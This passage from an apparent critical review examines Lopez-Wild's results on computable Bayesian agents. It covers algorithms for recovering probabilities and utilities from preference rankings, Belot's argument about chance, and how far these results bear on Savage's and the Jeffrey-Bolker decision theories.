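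An algorithm can fix a large number M and search for M non-overlapping simple events that together cover every possibility and pass a test. For every k from 0 to M − 1, any k of the events must together be strictly less likely than any k + 1 of them. The test consists of finitely many strict comparisons, so the search can confirm that a candidate passes. Some candidate must pass, because an atomless space divides into M equally likely events, and simple events can approximate these as closely as needed. For M = 1,000, a candidate passes if each event has a probability within 0.0000005 of 0.001.

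The test limits how unequal the pieces' probabilities can be. The average probability of a set of k + 1 pieces is (k + 1)/M, so at least one such set has at most that probability. Any k pieces are less likely than that set, so their combined probability is below (k + 1)/M. By the same reasoning, it is above (k − 1)/M.

Let R be the event that it rains tomorrow. The observer compares R with the first piece, the first two pieces, the first three, and so on, all in parallel. These unions get strictly likelier, so R can tie with at most one of them. Suppose M = 1,000 and the observer confirms that rain is likelier than the first 299 pieces and less likely than the first 301. He can stop there, even though the comparison with the first 300 has not settled and perhaps never will. The first 299 pieces have a probability above 0.298 and the first 301 have one below 0.302, so the probability of rain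 is between those numbers. In general the interval is at most 4/M wide, and he can narrow it by starting again with a larger M.

This is an algorithm in principle only. Running the test as stated for M = 1,000 takes about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ comparisons.

### What it means to have computable beliefs

Several philosophers already study Bayesian agents whose probabilities are computable. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando start from a classical theorem that a Bayesian's estimate of a quantity converges to the true value with probability 1 as evidence comes in. The theorem does not specify the sequences of evidence on which this happens. They show that, for computable agents and suitable quantities, these are the algorithmically random sequences, which pass every test in a certain class of computable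 tests for patterns. They call computability a natural constraint on a Bayesian agent, and in a footnote they set aside the conceptual questions it raises. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), they argue that computable probability suits more realistic reasoners, and use their results to answer skeptics about convergence theorems.

In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando asks when two agents with different starting beliefs will come to agree. She treats an agent as computable if its prior, the probabilities it holds before any evidence, is computable. If two such agents agree on which sequences are random, each assigns probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close. This holds for all the main definitions of randomness except one of the weakest.

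All of this work takes computable probabilities as given. Lopez-Wild shows that if an agent's beliefs are atomless, her probabilities are computable exactly when an algorithm can list which simple events she thinks are strictly likelier than which others. Computable probabilities easily yield such a list, because an algorithm can calculate any two of them more and more precisely until they separate, which happens unless they are equal. A theorist can therefore call an agent computable without assuming that she has any numbers in her head.

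An agent can have computable beliefs even if some of her probabilities are not computable. For example, an agent who is certain that a coin is fair has computable beliefs, but no algorithm can compute her probability that the first heads comes on a toss whose number encodes a program that halts. An algorithm can only approximate that probability from below.

The restriction to atomless beliefs matters for the argument in Belot's *That Does Not Compute*. David Lewis held that chances are part of the best scientific summary of what happens, and that a rational agent's credences should defer to them. Belot represents a world's history as an infinite binary sequence. He assumes that every computable sequence has a chance law and looks random by that law's standards. The law must then give that one sequence a positive probability, so an agent who defers to chance must give every computable sequence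 a positive probability. She therefore eventually learns to predict whichever computable sequence she observes.

No computable prior can learn every computable sequence. Belot adapts an argument of Putnam's to construct, for any such prior, a computable sequence that the prior never learns. The sequence continues with 0s until the prior assigns another 0 a probability above one half, then has a 1, and the pattern repeats. Belot thinks we should revise the account of chance or weaken the rule about deferring to it, since rationality should not require what no algorithm can do.

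Lopez-Wild's theorem does not directly show that an agent who followed Lewis's rule would be unable to list which events she finds likelier, because each computable sequence is an atom in her beliefs. The theorem does apply if she also considers infinitely many tosses of a fair coin that she regards as independent of everything else. The combined space has no atoms, and her probabilities for the original events are still uncomputable. By the theorem, no algorithm can list all her strict comparisons between simple events in the combined space.

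## What do the results show about real agents?

Like Belot in his complaint about Lewis, Lopez-Wild relies on the idea that rationality cannot require what no algorithm can do. He takes all real agents to be limited to what is computable, so a proof that something is uncomputable applies to all of them. His two representation theorems show what is possible and are harder to apply to any particular agent.

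### Between ideal and bounded rationality

Lopez-Wild develops the argument in "Computable Bayesian Epistemology" through a dispute between two philosophers, Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends the study of ideal believers, who have unlimited computing power. She objects that theorists who study limited believers must decide which limitations excuse a failure. They usually excuse someone who can't memorize a million data points but not someone with an implicit bias, and she thinks only convention separates the two. Thorstad counts only the limits of an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time. These include the size of her working memory but not its current contents.

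On Thorstad's view, what is rational for an agent still depends on her abilities, so there is no general answer to a question like whether beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Carr's ideal theory does give a general answer. But nobody can live up to it, and Lopez-Wild complains that it therefore makes a careful planner and a believer in horoscopes equally irrational. (That goes too far, because one can measure how badly someone's beliefs break the laws of probability, and the planner may come much closer to obeying them.)

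His compromise is a single limit for everybody, which he says covers "me, you, the computer I wrote this paper on, and my dog". On his view, if no algorithm can satisfy a norm, real agents have no obligation to satisfy it. This calls into question conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Ackerman, Freer and Roy proved in 2019 that no algorithm can carry it out in every case, even for an agent whose initial probabilities are computable. Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule such an agent should follow instead.

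The same limit has a use in physics. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and their starting positions determine every measurement result. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics*, propose a law that makes the starting positions algorithmically random, so that measurements show the usual quantum frequencies in the long run. An experimenter who knew the positions could spoil this by choosing each measurement to make the result "up". The theory therefore allows only computable sequences of measurements.

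It is less clear that we should stop at computability. Every real agent also has a finite memory, and we can assume this without specifying how much. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot always compare two fractions that it reads one after the other, because if they are long enough it will lose part of the first. But an agent that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms must compare a 0.6 chance of a prize with a 0.61 chance, and so on for fractions of any length, unless it is indifferent among all gambles. By this standard, no real agent that prefers one gamble to another could obey the axioms.

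Lopez-Wild could answer that memory is easy to extend. A person who runs out of memory can write things down, but no amount of paper makes an uncomputable function computable. That is a fair reason to treat the two limits differently, but an agent with endless paper is also an idealization, and Carr could ask why Lopez-Wild allows that one and not others.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" also has little bearing on the representation theorems, since neither proves that a norm is impossible to follow. Both theorems assume rankings that an algorithm can list, and they don't establish whether any person has such rankings.

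### Slow algorithms

Suppose an agent gives outcome *n* a utility of 1 if the *n*th computer program halts within 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can find each utility by running the program for up to that many steps, so her preferences are computable continuous. For *n* = 10 this could take about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ steps, and for infinitely many *n* no algorithm is much faster.

Lopez-Wild responds in a footnote to the worry about speed. He says his theorem gives general conditions under which it makes sense to ask for an efficient algorithm, and he leaves finding one for later. He also has a practical reason to start with computability, since mathematicians understand it much better than computational complexity.

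Lopez-Wild is right that nobody can find a fast algorithm where none exists. But his conditions do not distinguish the agent with enormous running times from one whose utilities an observer could learn in an afternoon. Suppose an agent cares about only ten outcomes and answers every question promptly. An observer who knows which outcomes she likes best and least can set their utilities at 1 and 0 and estimate the other eight by repeated halving. Ten questions narrow each utility to an interval less than a thousandth wide, so eighty questions are enough. Her utilities are easy to learn because she has few outcomes to rank and answers quickly, and the theorem does not assume either condition.

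### Complete rankings

Both theorems assume that the agent can compare any two options, of which there are usually infinitely many. Lopez-Wild mentions the usual objections, that this takes too much thought and that some options are incommensurable, but he keeps the assumption.

The observer's method for valuing the concertgoer's coin toss relies on completeness, which guarantees that one of his two searches halts. Suppose she can't compare the toss with any chance of the front row between 0.3 and 0.7. Then the searches at 1/3 and 2/3 both run forever. The observer can't distinguish this from a slow answer, so he never learns her utility or discovers that she violates completeness.

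Theorists often describe such an agent with a set of utility functions or probability measures. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild does this for belief. He concedes that a statistician can't reasonably be expected to have precise beliefs about, for instance, the space of all probability distributions over the real numbers. His method starts from what would surprise her. Someone tossing an oddly shaped coin may not know what to expect, but she would be surprised if twelve tosses alternated perfectly between heads and tails. She sets up a procedure that lists surprising sequences in levels, each stricter than the last. A prior fits her expectations if it gives the *n*th level a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm can eventually rule out any prior that doesn't fit, though it may never confirm that one does.

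Usually many priors fit, and someone who is happy with imprecise probabilities can keep them all. Anyone who wants a single prior can take a weighted average of several. A person who held one of the priors in the average would expect the average's probabilities to approach their own as the data accumulate.

Lopez-Wild also claims, incorrectly, that at least one computable prior always fits. Suppose all the levels are the same list, which covers every computable sequence but leaves out some others. The theory of algorithmic randomness provides such lists. A fitting prior must then give the whole list probability zero. If a computable prior fit, an algorithm could build a sequence toss by toss, always choosing a next toss that kept the probability above zero. That sequence would be computable but not on the list, which is a contradiction. His proof fails because it spreads probability along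 the branches of a tree without checking for dead ends.

### Finitely many choices

The theorems assume the observer can see the agent's whole ranking, but in practice he sees only a handful of choices. Suppose the concertgoer takes a back seat over a 0.5 chance of the front row, but gives it up for a 0.7 chance. Her utility for the back seat is then somewhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The observer can predict that she would also give it up for a 0.8 chance, but not whether she would for a 0.6 chance. A choice also doesn't show a strict preference, because someone who is indifferent still has to pick. He can test for indifference by adding a small bonus to the option she turned down and seeing whether she still turns it down.

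MacIver (2014), in *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, thinks the need for infinitely many questions "isn't that interesting", because finitely many give as good an approximation as one likes. That is true for any one outcome, but with infinitely many outcomes, the observer also needs a way to infer the utilities of those he didn't ask about. Suppose he has found that the agent's utilities for $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.7 and 1. Continuity alone doesn't constrain her utility for $75. If she always prefers more money, it is between 0.7 and 1, and if each extra dollar also matters less to her than the one before, it is at least 0.85.

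Economists often make such assumptions. Lopez-Wild doesn't need them because each entry on his agent's list is a ball, which represents a preference about infinitely many gambles at once, more than an observer could learn from any single choice.

We also cannot tell from finitely many choices whether an agent's preferences are computable. Each choice between simple gambles amounts to a linear inequality with rational coefficients. If any utilities satisfy all the inequalities, some rational ones do, and an algorithm can extend these to a bounded, continuous utility function over the other outcomes. But if there are infinitely many outcomes, an uncomputable function could fit the same choices. The case for treating people as computable therefore has to come from what we know about brains.

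### Calculating utilities, or acting as if one did

An observer with a complete record of the agent's preferences still could not tell how she makes decisions. Two investors might, for example, both have wealth that always stays between $1 and $1 million. One calculates expected utilities, using the logarithm of her wealth as her utility function. The other has never heard of utility and ranks gambles by their geometric mean. If the second investor is offered an even chance of ending up with $50 or $180, she multiplies the two amounts, takes the square root, and gets about $95, so she prefers a sure $100. The investors always agree, because the logarithm of a gamble's geometric mean is its expected logarithm, and Lopez-Wild's algorithm would return the same utility function for both.

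MacIver (2021), in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory*, points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem loses information, so one cannot reconstruct an agent's decision procedure from its output. Making the utility function computable does not restore that information. This will not bother a behaviorist. For a mentalist, the result removes one reason to doubt that an agent calculates with her utility function, since nobody could calculate with an uncomputable one, but it doesn't show that she does.

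### Savage's theorem and its rival

The utility theorem covers only gambles with known chances, so it does not apply to a bet on an election or the stock market. Leonard Savage's representation theorem covers such bets. Savage's agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If her ranking obeys his axioms, it determines her probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, her utilities. Lopez-Wild proposes asking whether an algorithm could compute both from her choices.

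His existing theorems seem to provide most of what is needed to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. An observer can ask whether the concertgoer would rather have a front-row seat if it rains tomorrow or if a coin lands heads. If she picks rain, she thinks rain is more likely. Enough of these choices give a ranking of events by likelihood, which the probability theorem converts into numerical probabilities. Any act with finitely many outcomes can then be treated as a gamble with known probabilities, so the utility theorem applies. This method requires the prize to be worth the same to her in every state. She might prefer an umbrella if it rains to an umbrella if the coin lands heads, even if she thinks rain is less likely than heads.

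Lopez-Wild's probability theorem does not fit Savage's original theorem exactly. Savage's agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, and her probabilities need only be finitely additive. Lopez-Wild's theorem requires a countable list of simple events and a continuity condition that implies countable additivity. A computable version of Savage's theorem would therefore have to cover fewer acts and assume more about how the agent ranks them.

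In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) think Savage's framework is the wrong one for an agent who is part of the world she reasons about. They want her to be able to represent every proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself (richness), without having to consider events she thinks are impossible (austerity). Having both is hard in Savage's framework. If the states include facts about what she will do, the act of walking to work must have an outcome even in the state where she takes the bus, and she has to rank acts she knows cannot happen.

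Herrmann and colleagues prefer a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent ranks propositions. *Coherent Care* explains that the *available acts* in this framework are events that the agent can make true, whereas Savage's acts are functions that she applies to the world. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will take the bus and be on time, which is worth 10, and a 0.1 chance that she will take it and be late, which is worth 2. Taking the bus is then worth (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 8. She never has to consider what walking would lead to in a world where she takes the bus.

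Austere agents may do worse in some decision problems. In the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defender of the framework suggests that talk about what would have happened is often about what the agent can learn for next time. Another commenter doubts that this helps with the transparent Newcomb problem, where a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if he expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The commenter suspects that an austere agent gets at most $1,000 the first time and only afterward learns that a different policy would pay better.

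The harder problem for Lopez-Wild's purposes is that preferences in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework need not determine probabilities. Suppose proposition A and its negation each have probability 0.5, and their values are 1 and −1. We can multiply every proposition's probability by 1 + 0.2*v*, where *v* is its value, and divide its value by the same number. A then has probability 0.6 and value 5/6, and its negation has probability 0.4 and value −5/4. As long as all the original values stay safely above −5, the new numbers satisfy the same rules and give the same ranking of propositions. An algorithm given only the ranking therefore cannot determine whether A's probability is 0.5 or 0.6.

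Savage avoids this by letting the observer attach any prize to any event, whether or not the agent thinks the combination is possible. The acts that Herrmann and colleagues object to therefore help make her probabilities measurable. Without these acts, the observer can instead ask her directly whether she thinks A is more likely than its negation. Joyce proved a version of the Jeffrey-Bolker theorem that adds likelihood comparisons of this kind to the agent's preferences, and Lopez-Wild's probability theorem also takes them as its input.
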